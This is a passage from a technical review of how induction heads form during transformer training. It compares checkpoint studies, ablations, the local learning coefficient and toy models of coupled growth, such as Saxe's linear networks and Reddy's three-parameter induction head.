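Several measures change together, but this gives little evidence about why they change fast. The score, the bump and the turn in the path all depend on the model's predictions, so they reveal the circuit only once it works. Induction attention is closer to the mechanism, but a head can attend to the right position only if the previous-token record and the match are both in place. A further measure, taken from the weights, also combined the two. The paper has no separate curve for previous-token heads during training. Such a curve would be needed to tell whether these heads were ready early, as conjunctive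 completion allows, or grew along with the rest, as coupled growth predicts.

For the larger models, even the speed of the change is uncertain, because the researchers saved these models only each time the number of training steps doubled. The models with up to 16 layers have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these is inside the window. The evidence that the change is abrupt comes mainly from the small models, which had around 40 snapshots during their transition.

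The researchers also raised the possibility that the transition happens when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, and that induction heads are one of several results. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other combinations, which could together matter more than induction. This common cause would explain why everything changes at once, but not why models suddenly start combining heads. An abrupt change in an overall measure also doesn't require an abrupt change in any one component, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, many heads can each develop gradually and together produce a sharp transition.

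### Do induction heads account for most in-context learning?

The broad hypothesis has fared worst when in-context learning means picking up a task from a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head produces a compact signal for the task, such as "give the capital" when the prompt lists countries with their capitals. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for a task, then insert that average while the model processes prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. The more this raises the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head scores.

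Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was only 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated, and function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads. Researchers who remove the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove part of the function-vector mechanism, and attribute all the damage to the loss of induction.

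Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and a new case to solve. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

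The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities. The comparison on tasks with worked examples somewhat favors function-vector heads, because researchers identify these heads by their effect on such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by testing on different tasks from those they had used to find the heads.

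The balance also depends on how a model acquires its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model of 3 billion parameters with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and with one that applied the same block of layers several times. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores harmed the grown and looped models more than the standard one, both on tasks with examples and in predicting late tokens, although function-vector heads still mattered.

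Induction heads might still be needed while a model is learning. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that they appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier in training, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt favor the conjecture that induction is a stepping stone, and that those heads stop doing it once the model has learned something better. The alternative is that the heads do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. The first idea doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing those same heads still does a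 lot of harm.

Testing whether other in-context abilities depend on the transition requires interfering with training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on normal text but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. These tokens, which completed a pair already seen in the same text, made up 31.7% of the data. This left little training signal for induction. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect (93.5%).

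The usual transition did not occur. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever put more than 80% of its attention on the matching position, compared with 12 in the normal model, and that head developed gradually. Yet the model learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming a capital that appeared nowhere in the prompt, at about the same time as the normal model. At the end of training, it was right 22.1% of the time across 34 such tasks, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. When the examples could include the right answer by chance, the two models were about equally accurate.

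Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500 for the normal model, using only tokens that induction could not predict, and the sudden improvement disappeared. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues recorded mostly reflects the copying of repeated text, which is common enough in ordinary documents to change the shape of the whole loss curve. The experiment doesn't rule out that a little induction helps the other abilities, because some matching survived and function-vector heads still formed. Accuracy was also low in both models, and harder tasks might depend on induction even though these did not.

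## Later studies of language-model checkpoints

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with no MLPs and about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public text dataset. Their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, includes a training curve for previous-token heads, which Olsson and colleagues' paper lacked, as well as one for induction heads.

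Two heads in the first layer became previous-token heads, and two in the second became induction heads. Attention to the preceding token began to rise in some first-layer heads before step 6,500. In the two that became previous-token heads, it rose between about steps 6,500 and 17,000. The induction heads' attention to the matching position began to rise at about step 8,500, while the previous-token heads were still improving.

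The weights showed a link between the two layers even sooner. Hoogland and colleagues measured K-composition, the extent to which one head's output feeds another head's key, with the score

$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^{\text{ind}\top} W_K^{\text{ind}} \, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \rVert}{\lVert W_Q^{\text{ind}\top} W_K^{\text{ind}} \rVert \; \lVert W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the same chain of matrices as in the "Zarn Vole" example. From about step 900, the future induction heads began composing with first-layer heads. Later they kept composing with the two previous-token heads, while their scores with other first-layer heads fell.

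The overlap fits poorly with the strictest version of conjunctive completion, in which the previous-token heads would be close to full strength before the induction heads began to form. It fits coupled growth better, especially if the parts grow in sequence. Previous-token attention may have started early because it helped with common sequences of three and four tokens, which the model became much better at between steps 900 and 6,500. But the researchers only observed this run, so the overlapping curves don't show that either part caused the other to grow.

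### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues tried to find the stages of training without knowing in advance what circuits to look for. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of how freely the weights can change without making the loss worse.

Suppose the loss rises as *w*² when one weight *w* moves away from its best value. Keeping the extra loss below a small amount ε then confines *w* to a range proportional to ε^(1/2). If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), which is much wider when ε is small. With several independent weights the ranges multiply, so the exponents add. In general, the volume of nearby weight settings with an extra loss below ε shrinks as

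$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and λ is the local learning coefficient. A weight with a *w*² effect adds 1/2 to it, a weight with a *w*⁴ effect adds 1/4, and an unused weight adds nothing. The coefficient is therefore a rough indication of how many weights the model is really using.

The researchers estimated the coefficient λ by sampling. From each checkpoint they started 20 random walks of 200 steps, each pulled back toward the starting point, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means a low λ. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. The estimates were stable anyway, and the researchers regard the reason as an open problem.

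They placed a boundary wherever the curve of estimates levelled off, which gave five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What the model learned | Change in loss | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Use of position; common short phrases | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads; better use of context | −0.40 | +8.6 |
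| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing identified | −0.34 | +1.8 |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different initial weights and data order. The slight fall in λ during stage 3 is odd, because it means the model became simpler while its loss improved. Reorganization could produce such a fall, since dropping an old solution frees the weights it used. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that the fall may involve an interaction between heads.

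The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics with its own explanation of sudden change. For a Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples, the theory scores each region of possible weights by approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *L* is the loss in that region, and the learner favours the region with the lowest score. When *n* is small, a simple solution can win despite a higher loss. The first term grows faster than the second, so at some value of *n* the preference switches quickly to a more accurate and more complex solution. A switch between two complete solutions would resemble reorganization. But training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. Its usual examples also have λ rising at each switch, so they don't account for stage 3.

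### Do the stages need a special theory?

A reader commenting on Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024) objected that the stages are only roughly discrete and that a simpler idea predicts them. The reader argued that many abilities need several components, so each ability improves along an S-shaped curve, and when it improves depends on when the model develops the missing components. On this account, the model starts with pairs of tokens because it isn't yet using positions. Once it uses positions, it can learn longer phrases and attend to the preceding token. After it has previous-token heads, it can learn induction.

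The researchers' later wording is somewhat closer to this view. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the first version of their paper, described "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". In the paper's 2025 version, they call the stages approximate and expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. They also acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for calling a curve level, and whether researchers measure its slope against the number of steps or its logarithm.

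A participant in Baker's dialogue *singular learning theory and bridging from ml to brain* suggested that larger systems may have no clear plateau, with induction heads as an example, but that critical points, where the gradient is zero, may still dominate training. This could serve as a partial defence, but it is hard to test without defining "dominate".

The objection seems right about the order of events, which the head scores show without the coefficient. The coefficient is more useful as a detector, because it located the boundaries without using any measure of induction. Neither side explains why induction heads form suddenly. The objection doesn't help to choose between conjunctive completion and coupled growth, because both explanations start from the assumption that induction needs several components.

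### When the heads appear in larger models

Xu's three models were larger and trained on far more text. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, but it uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

Xu screened the heads with 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair "A B" among random filler and ended with a second "A". A head's induction score is its attention from the final "A" to "B", divided by a baseline for evenly spread attention. The score measures this matching but doesn't test whether the head copies "B". Xu counted a head as an induction head if its score was at least 50.

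Induction heads appeared after about 6 billion tokens of training in Pythia and about 10 billion in OLMo. OLMoE already had them at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. All of these points fall within roughly the first 2% of training.

The dates are mostly upper limits, because Xu had only eight to ten checkpoints per model. Pythia's induction heads could have formed at any time between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. A separate calibration in the same study narrows this range, because it found that Pythia already had a head with a score of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That agrees with the date Yin and Steinhardt found and is close to the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models.

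OLMo's date depends on the number of induction heads required. One of its three final induction heads passed the threshold by 2 billion tokens and a second by 10 billion, but Xu's date of 23 billion is for the first checkpoint with three induction heads. Each model is also a single training run, and the models differ in architecture and training data, both of which could affect timing, so the differences between the models' dates mean little.

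Xu also looked for signs that a head was developing before its induction score rose. The participation ratio is roughly the number of independent directions in a head's output across the 2,000 sequences. If $p_i$ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction *i*, the ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

A head that always writes in the same direction has a ratio of 1. In the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head's induction score was still 0.2. That score reached 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. Across the three models, the ratio rose one or two checkpoints before an induction head passed the threshold. For previous-token heads, the ratio and the attention score rose at the same checkpoint.

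These lead times compare two measurements of the same head, so they don't show whether previous-token heads came before induction heads. A head can also have a high ratio without doing induction, since many heads respond differently to different tokens. Pythia's strongest head may have been doing something other than induction at 0.54 billion tokens.

Xu's milestone for previous-token heads was the first checkpoint where at least 30 heads scored 30 or more for attention to the preceding token. OLMo reached it at 117 billion tokens, long after its induction heads appeared. However, an induction circuit may need only one or two previous-token heads. Other early signs in these model families, including the repetition bias that Gopalani and Hu (2025) observed early in the training of Pythia and OLMo in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, have the same limitation as evidence about the circuit.

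### How sharp is the change?

Pythia's strongest induction head went from a score of 3.9 to 172 between two neighbouring checkpoints. The interval between them is only 1.7% of training, so the change looks like a vertical jump on a graph with a linear horizontal axis. It looks like a slope on a logarithmic axis that starts at the first checkpoint, where the interval takes up 15% of the width.

A logarithmic axis stretches early training and compresses late training, so it can also make a change look sharper. This happens with the induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' shorter run, where stages 3 and 4 together take up 21% of the steps but only 9% of a logarithmic axis:

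| Stage | Share of steps | Share of a logarithmic axis from step 1 | Fall in loss per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 11% | 18% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 4% | 2% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 17% | 6% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 66% | 10% | 0.22 |

The share of training that a period takes up also depends on the length of the run. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a quarter of a 10-billion-token run but less than 1% of a 300-billion-token run.

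The ratio between the end of a change and its start doesn't depend on the length of the run. Stage 4 lasted from step 8,500 to step 17,000, a factor of two, and the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans the same factor. In both cases the change took as long as all the training before it. That is fast compared with the rest of a long run, but far from instantaneous.

Whether the change looks sudden depends on the measure as well as the axis. The last column of the table shows no sudden drop in the overall loss when the induction heads formed. The loss fell by 0.43 nats per doubling of steps in stage 2, and at nearly the same rate in stages 3 and 4. These are averages over whole stages, so they could hide a short bump like the one that Olsson and colleagues saw.

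Counting heads above a threshold can have the opposite effect. The count stays at zero while the heads improve, then jumps when several pass the threshold at about the same time. Only a handful of heads in each model score above Xu's threshold of 50. When Xu counted every Pythia head above the noise level of about 2, there were already 20 at step 1,000 and 33 at step 5,000.

The most useful graph for testing coupled growth would plot the strength of each part on a logarithmic scale against training steps on a linear scale. Steady doubling, as in the earlier example, would appear as a straight line. Drawing that line requires many checkpoints before the transition, but Xu's Pythia data has none between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, a gap that covers most of the period of interest.

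### Changing heads and a lasting ability

Xu's early and final groups of induction heads overlap by only about a third. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In Pythia, one of the two leading heads fell from 164 to about the threshold of 50, while a head outside the early group reached 113. OLMo gained heads without losing any. The overlap stayed between 20% and 50% at thresholds from 30 to 100, so small score changes near the threshold don't fully explain the turnover.

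Xu removed groups of heads and measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct "B". Removing the Pythia heads that later faded lowered this accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed, but had no effect on it at the end of training. By then these heads had become attention sinks, the usual name for heads that attend mainly to the first token.

In OLMoE, removing the fading heads lowered performance by 10.3 points at first and by 4.0 points at the end. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. One of these was the head whose induction score had fallen from 156 to 1, and removing it alone still lowered performance by 3.1 points.

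Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism for induction, which starts by finding the earlier copy of the current token. Duplicate-token heads could perform this first step. Another OLMoE head attended to duplicates throughout training and never scored above 1 for induction. Removing it reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The induction score therefore misses heads that the ability depends on. But Xu didn't trace the connections between these heads, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

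Xu concludes that the ability is stable while the heads behind it change, but the evidence for changing heads is stronger than the evidence for a stable ability. Early in training, removing one group of heads from Pythia or OLMoE lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so their accuracy must have been at least that high. By the end, the models were right on only about 4 to 5% of the test sequences, so the ability had weakened on this test. The test may be unnatural, since one repeated token among more than 200 random ones is weak evidence that a pattern will continue. The low final accuracy also makes small differences noisy, which is why Xu compared each removal with several random ones.

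The persistence test is harder to interpret because an ability can last while the heads behind it change. In Pythia, almost 98% of training came after the checkpoint at which Xu first recorded induction heads. Heads could exchange roles during that time whether the original circuit formed by conjunctive completion, coupled growth or reorganization. The loss of an induction head by 300 billion tokens is therefore poor evidence that the network replaced an older solution at 2 billion.

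The test is more informative close to the transition. Researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints from before the loss falls until just after, and would have to track both where each head attends and the effect of removing it. Evidence that the heads serving the earlier solution lost that role just as the induction circuit took over would favour reorganization. If they kept it, the case for reorganization would be much weaker, even if none of the same heads remained in the circuit at the end of training.

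## Simple models of parts that must be learned together

Checkpoints can show that two parts of a circuit grow at the same time, but not whether either makes the other grow. In a simple enough model, the equations contain every influence of one part on another, so researchers can calculate how each part affects the other's growth. The smallest such models have two or three adjustable numbers.

### Needing every part does not create a plateau

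An induction circuit works only if all its parts work, but this alone does not explain the sudden change. Suppose two parts each improve at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over a training run, and the circuit's strength is their product. After a fraction *t* of the run, each part is at *t* and the circuit's strength is *t*². The strength is 0.25 halfway through the run and 0.56 after three quarters, and it takes 63% of the run to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. It grows faster as training goes on, but there is no long flat stretch followed by a jump.

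More parts make the bend sharper. With ten parts, the product passes 0.1 after 79% of the run and 0.9 after 99%. But Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into only five steps, and with five parts the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 35% of the run. A conjunction alone therefore doesn't explain the sudden formation. Either one of the parts appears suddenly for a separate reason, or the parts don't grow steadily.

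### Two parts that speed each other up

Gradient descent gives a reason why they wouldn't grow steadily. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of two parts, and let the loss depend on how far their product is from 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then changes the parts at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

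The factor 1 − *ab* is the remaining error. The other factor is the strength of the other part, so a weak *b* makes *a* grow slowly, and a weak *a* does the same to *b*. If the two start equal, their product *u* = *ab* follows d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(1 − *u*), and the time it takes to get from $u_0$ to *u* is

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{u\,(1-u_0)}{u_0\,(1-u)}$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this formula for linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently because its weights multiply one another.

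The times in the table are for models in which every part starts at 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is about 1,000 training steps.

| Strength of the whole circuit | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 98.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 100.0 |

A single part learns fastest at the start, when its error is largest. When two parts must be learned together, most of the drop in loss comes after a delay. At *t* = 2.3, both parts are ten times as strong as at the start, but their product is only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by 2%. The same equation describes learning before, during and after the drop.

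Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual influence the dynamical feedback principle. They also describe how it fails when *b* starts out much larger than *a*. Gradient flow keeps *a*² − *b*² constant, so *b* stays nearly fixed while *a* grows almost as if it were the only part. Coupled growth therefore produces a plateau only when at least two parts start weak.

### A third part and the saddle point

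With three parts, the rate for *a* becomes *bc*(1 − *abc*). At the start, *bc* is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the corresponding factor with two parts. The circuit takes 98 units of time to reach a strength of 0.1, then about two more to reach 0.9. The drop takes about as long as it did with two parts, but it looks more sudden because the third part lengthens the plateau before it.

The length of the plateau also depends on where the parts start. If they start at 0.001, a circuit of two parts reaches 0.1 at 5.8 instead of 3.5, while a circuit of three needs 998 units of time. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds in a class of networks with smooth nonlinear units. If *r* layers start at a small scale ε and the others at a normal scale, the time needed to leave the plateau is proportional to

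- a constant that doesn't depend on ε, for *r* = 1
- log(1/ε), for *r* = 2
- 1/ε^(*r*−2), for *r* ≥ 3

Adding layers that start at a normal scale changes only the constants. The proof covers fully connected networks without attention, and it requires some linear correlation between the input and the target. Matching in a task like Singh and colleagues' lacks this correlation, because no single token indicates which of the two labels is right. The theorem therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't apply to induction heads.

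Learning is slow to start because the parts begin near a saddle point at zero. At a saddle point, every gradient is zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If all the parts are exactly zero, learning never starts. With two parts, moving both from 0 to a small ε lowers the loss by about ε², and moving them in opposite directions raises it by about as much. With three parts, the change is only about ε³. For ε = 0.01, that is a millionth instead of a ten-thousandth. The loss is therefore nearly flat around the saddle, and the plateau lasts until the parts move away from it.

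In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, every stationary point other than the best solution is a saddle. Training can slow down near these saddles for a very long time, but there are no worse local minima where it could get stuck.

The circuit forms much sooner if one part has a head start. If one of three parts starts at 0.5 and the other two at 0.01, the circuit reaches 0.1 after about 7 units of time instead of 98. In a language model, a previous-token head that had already half formed because it helps predict common phrases could therefore help the circuit form much sooner, even though the head would not yet copy anything from context.

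### From numbers to vectors and matrices

An attention head has thousands of weights, and "the strength of a part" has to stand for some property of all of them together. Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022), whose toy model Singh and colleagues later extended, replaced the two numbers with vectors. The target is a matrix with entries $a_i b_j$, and training has to find vectors *x* and *y* whose products $x_i y_j$ reproduce it. A matrix made from one pair of vectors in this way has rank 1. Gradient flow changes *x* at the rate

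$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,(b \cdot y) - x\,\lVert y \rVert^2$$

and *y* in the corresponding way. The second term shrinks whatever *x* contains at the start. The first adds a component in the right direction, *a*, at a speed that depends on how well *y* already matches *b*.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.04. The match between *y* and *b* therefore starts close to zero even if the vectors are not small, so the tiny starting values in the simpler calculation are less artificial.

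The loss falls at first because the useless parts of *x* and *y* decay, then stays level while the correct parts are still small, and then drops. The plateau also follows an early improvement in Singh and colleagues' network, but in the toy model this improvement comes only from removing random errors.

Jermyn and Shlegeris then made the target a sum of several such products, which raises its rank. With vectors of 100 dimensions and a target of rank 100, the plateau disappeared. A hundred random vectors span the whole space, so every part of the target provides a usable gradient from the start. The model also learns different parts at different times, which spreads out the drop in loss. This explanation is convincing for full rank, but it doesn't account for why the plateau was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1.

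Attention heads have low rank in this sense. If a head works in 64 dimensions, its query and key matrices combine into a matrix of rank at most 64, even when the residual stream has 768 dimensions or more. The models therefore give some reason to expect plateaus in attention heads.

Jermyn and Shlegeris also tried a model closer to an attention head, in which one pair of low-rank matrices is multiplied by another. One pair can represent where the head attends and the other what it copies. They left out the softmax and used a deliberately artificial loss, the distance from a target head. The gradient for each pair includes a number that measures how well the other pair matches its target. Early in training this number can be negative, and gradient descent then pushes the pair being updated away from its target. The system first has to reach a region where the signs agree. Many such regions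 exist, because flipping the signs of two matrices leaves the head unchanged. In an example with rank-2 matrices, the loss stayed flat and then fell suddenly.

### Three vectors, with some held fixed

Singh and colleagues used three vectors and the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

where the asterisks mark the target values. When they trained all three vectors together, the loss had a long plateau and then a transition. When they held *c* at its target value from the start, the plateau was shorter but a transition remained. When they held both *b* and *c*, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. The table of times shows the same progression from right to left, as the wait for a strength of 0.1 shrinks from 98 to 3.5 and then to 0.1.

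The researchers chose three vectors because they had found three interacting groups of steps in their transformer. The toy model therefore illustrates that finding and doesn't independently predict the number of parts. It is meant to show what clamping should reveal if the coupled-growth explanation is right.

The toy model also reproduces the problem that Singh and colleagues found with progress measures in their transformer. They tracked *a* during normal training by its angle to its target and by the loss with perfect versions of *b* and *c*. Both measures changed abruptly, although *a* changes smoothly when only *a* is left to learn.

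### Does the result depend on the optimizer and the loss?

Most transformers, including Singh and colleagues', are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. This is a problem for the coupled-growth model, in which the plateau depends on small gradients producing small steps. If the gradients had no noise, Adam would move *a* and *b* at a roughly constant speed however small those gradients were. Their product would then grow steadily, roughly as *t*², with no long plateau.

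Real training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise to the gradient. When the noise is much larger than the useful part of the gradient, Adam mainly divides by the size of the noise. The average step is then proportional to the useful part again, and the coupling returns. So how much Adam weakens coupled growth depends on how noisy the gradients are during the plateau.

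Readers of Jermyn and Shlegeris's work asked how using Adam would affect the results, among other questions, and some ran quick experiments. Adam left most of the results unchanged, but the plateau came back at full rank, perhaps because more of the vectors competed to represent the same part of the target. In a separate test at rank 1, a variant of Adam seemed only to speed up learning. Readers also asked about replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. With cross-entropy, the loss had two plateaus at rank 2, training had trouble reaching the best solution at rank 10, and the result at full rank was much as before. These were informal trials with few runs, and one reader warned against interpreting single runs.

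Nobody in the discussion settled what a softmax inside the model would do. Jermyn and Shlegeris also left open whether some sudden drops are unrelated to multiple parts, and whether some low-rank tasks with several parts have no sudden drop. Such a task would count against their explanation more directly than an unrelated drop would.

### An induction head with three parameters

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) reintroduced the softmax. It started from a small transformer and replaced it with successively simpler models that still behaved the same way.

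Each input contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item. At least one of the eight belonged to the same class as the target, and the network had to choose the target's label from 32 possibilities. In the run Reddy examined in most detail, 80% of the training inputs used new classes with random labels, so the network could get them right only by using the context. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP classifier. Reddy trained it with ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam.

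On new classes, accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped to 100%. Reddy tracked four progress measures:

| Progress measure | When it rose |
|---|---|
| First-layer attention from a token to the preceding token | At the transition |
| Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | At the transition |
| Probability of predicting one of the labels in the context | During the slow phase |
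| Second-layer attention from the target to all the labels together | During the slow phase |

In the slow phase, the network was learning to guess among the eight labels it could see, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The two parts of the induction circuit appeared later, at the same time. That fits coupled growth better than it fits a previous-token head that forms early. But both parts were measured by attention weights, so the scores before the softmax could have grown slowly without the measurements showing it.

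Reddy then asked whether anything learned in the slow phase was necessary for the jump. Attention to the labels might prepare the induction head, either by itself or as a result of learning to guess from the context. Or learning to guess from the context might prepare it without any special attention to labels.

To test these possibilities, Reddy replaced all the attention weights with three numbers:

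- β₁ is the extra score that a first-layer token gives to the token just before it.
- α is how strongly the target matches its own content against the record at each position.
- β₂ is the extra score that the target gives to every position that holds a label.

This model had copying between positions built in, but its classifier still had to learn from scratch. It reproduced the four curves, although its transition came earlier and shortened the slow phase. Reddy then fixed β₂ at zero so that the target could not favor labels as such. The jump and the other measures stayed the same, which rules out both explanations that depend on attention to the labels.

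To test whether the induction circuit can form without the network learning to guess from the context, Reddy reduced the number of possible labels to eight and put all eight in every context, so that guessing from the context was no better than guessing at random. Only two of six networks then learned the task. The other four improved slowly and settled on a worse solution. Learning to guess from the context therefore makes the induction circuit much more likely to form, but it isn't strictly necessary.

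### A classifier that learns first

To explain this, Reddy reduced the classifier to one number as well. The number ξ measures how much more strongly the classifier responds to a label's own vector than to the vectors of other labels. With *N* labels in the context and *L* possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}$$

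The fraction in *y* is the first layer's attention to the preceding token. Multiplying it by α gives *y*, the second layer's score for the correct label. A softmax turns *y* into attention, and ξ determines how much this attention changes the prediction. The quantities *z* and *z*′ are the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context and over the labels missing from it, respectively. Reddy calls the structure three nested logits because each score goes through a softmax and then becomes part of the next score.

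Suppose all three parameters start at exactly zero. Only ξ has a gradient, of size

$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

or about 0.044 with 32 labels and eight in the context. This gradient comes from the easy part of the task, ruling out labels that aren't in the context. The gradient for α is zero until ξ has grown, and the gradient for β₁ is zero until α has grown as well. But α doesn't have to wait for β₁, because even with β₁ at zero, the first layer gives a ninth of its attention to the preceding token. The parameters therefore develop in the order ξ, α, β₁, and the last two grow quickly once ξ is large enough. Reddy describes the easy early task as an "intrinsic curriculum", because it prepares the network for the harder one without anyone having arranged the training data for that purpose.

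If every label is in the context, then *L* = *N* and the gradient for ξ disappears too. Close to zero, the correct label's lead is then approximately

$$z \approx \frac{\xi\,\alpha}{(2N+1)(N+1)}$$

which is a product of two weak parts, and zero becomes a saddle. One route away from it leads to the induction head. The other leads to a poor solution, which the equations suggest is a reversed version of the head. With ξ and α both negative, the target attends away from the correct label and the classifier votes against the labels it attends to. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw a similar "anti-induction" head when their task had only two possible labels. Both of them were then in every context, so this was also a case of *L* = *N*.

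### How nested softmaxes make a cliff

The equations also show why the loss falls so steeply. Suppose β₁ rises from 0 to 2, which increases the first layer's attention to the preceding token from 11% to 48%. With *N* = 8 and *L* = 32, the resulting fall in loss depends heavily on the other two parameters:

| | α = 1 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| ξ = 10 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

The same improvement in the previous-token head has about 90 times as much effect in the bottom right cell as in the top left. In a plain product, making one factor six times as large and another ten times as large would multiply the effect by 60. The softmaxes account for the rest because they respond weakly to low scores and strongly to intermediate ones. Reddy calls the steep region a cliff in the loss landscape, which is the loss as a surface over all possible parameter values. Gradient descent takes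 larger steps where the surface is steeper, so the parameters change faster when they reach the cliff.

Reddy's model differs from symmetric coupled growth, in which all the parts play the same role and rise together from small starting values. In symmetric growth, the length of the plateau depends on how small those values are, and the plateau never ends if they are exactly zero. Reddy's model can start at exactly zero because ξ can begin growing on its own. Its parts are coupled in sequence, with one element of conjunctive completion, since the classifier develops early and for a separate purpose. Neither ξ nor the classifier's earlier skill has to disappear at the transition, so the only reorganization is that the model puts that skill to a new use.

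The model leaves out the randomness of training and the noise from the item vectors, and it uses one typical value for the number of tokens that compete for the first layer's attention. Many language models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final vector into logits, a technique called weight tying. Reddy points out that this may align the classifier with the labels from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary. If so, a model with tied weights should go through the transition earlier than an otherwise identical model without them, which could be tested.

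### What a toy model can establish

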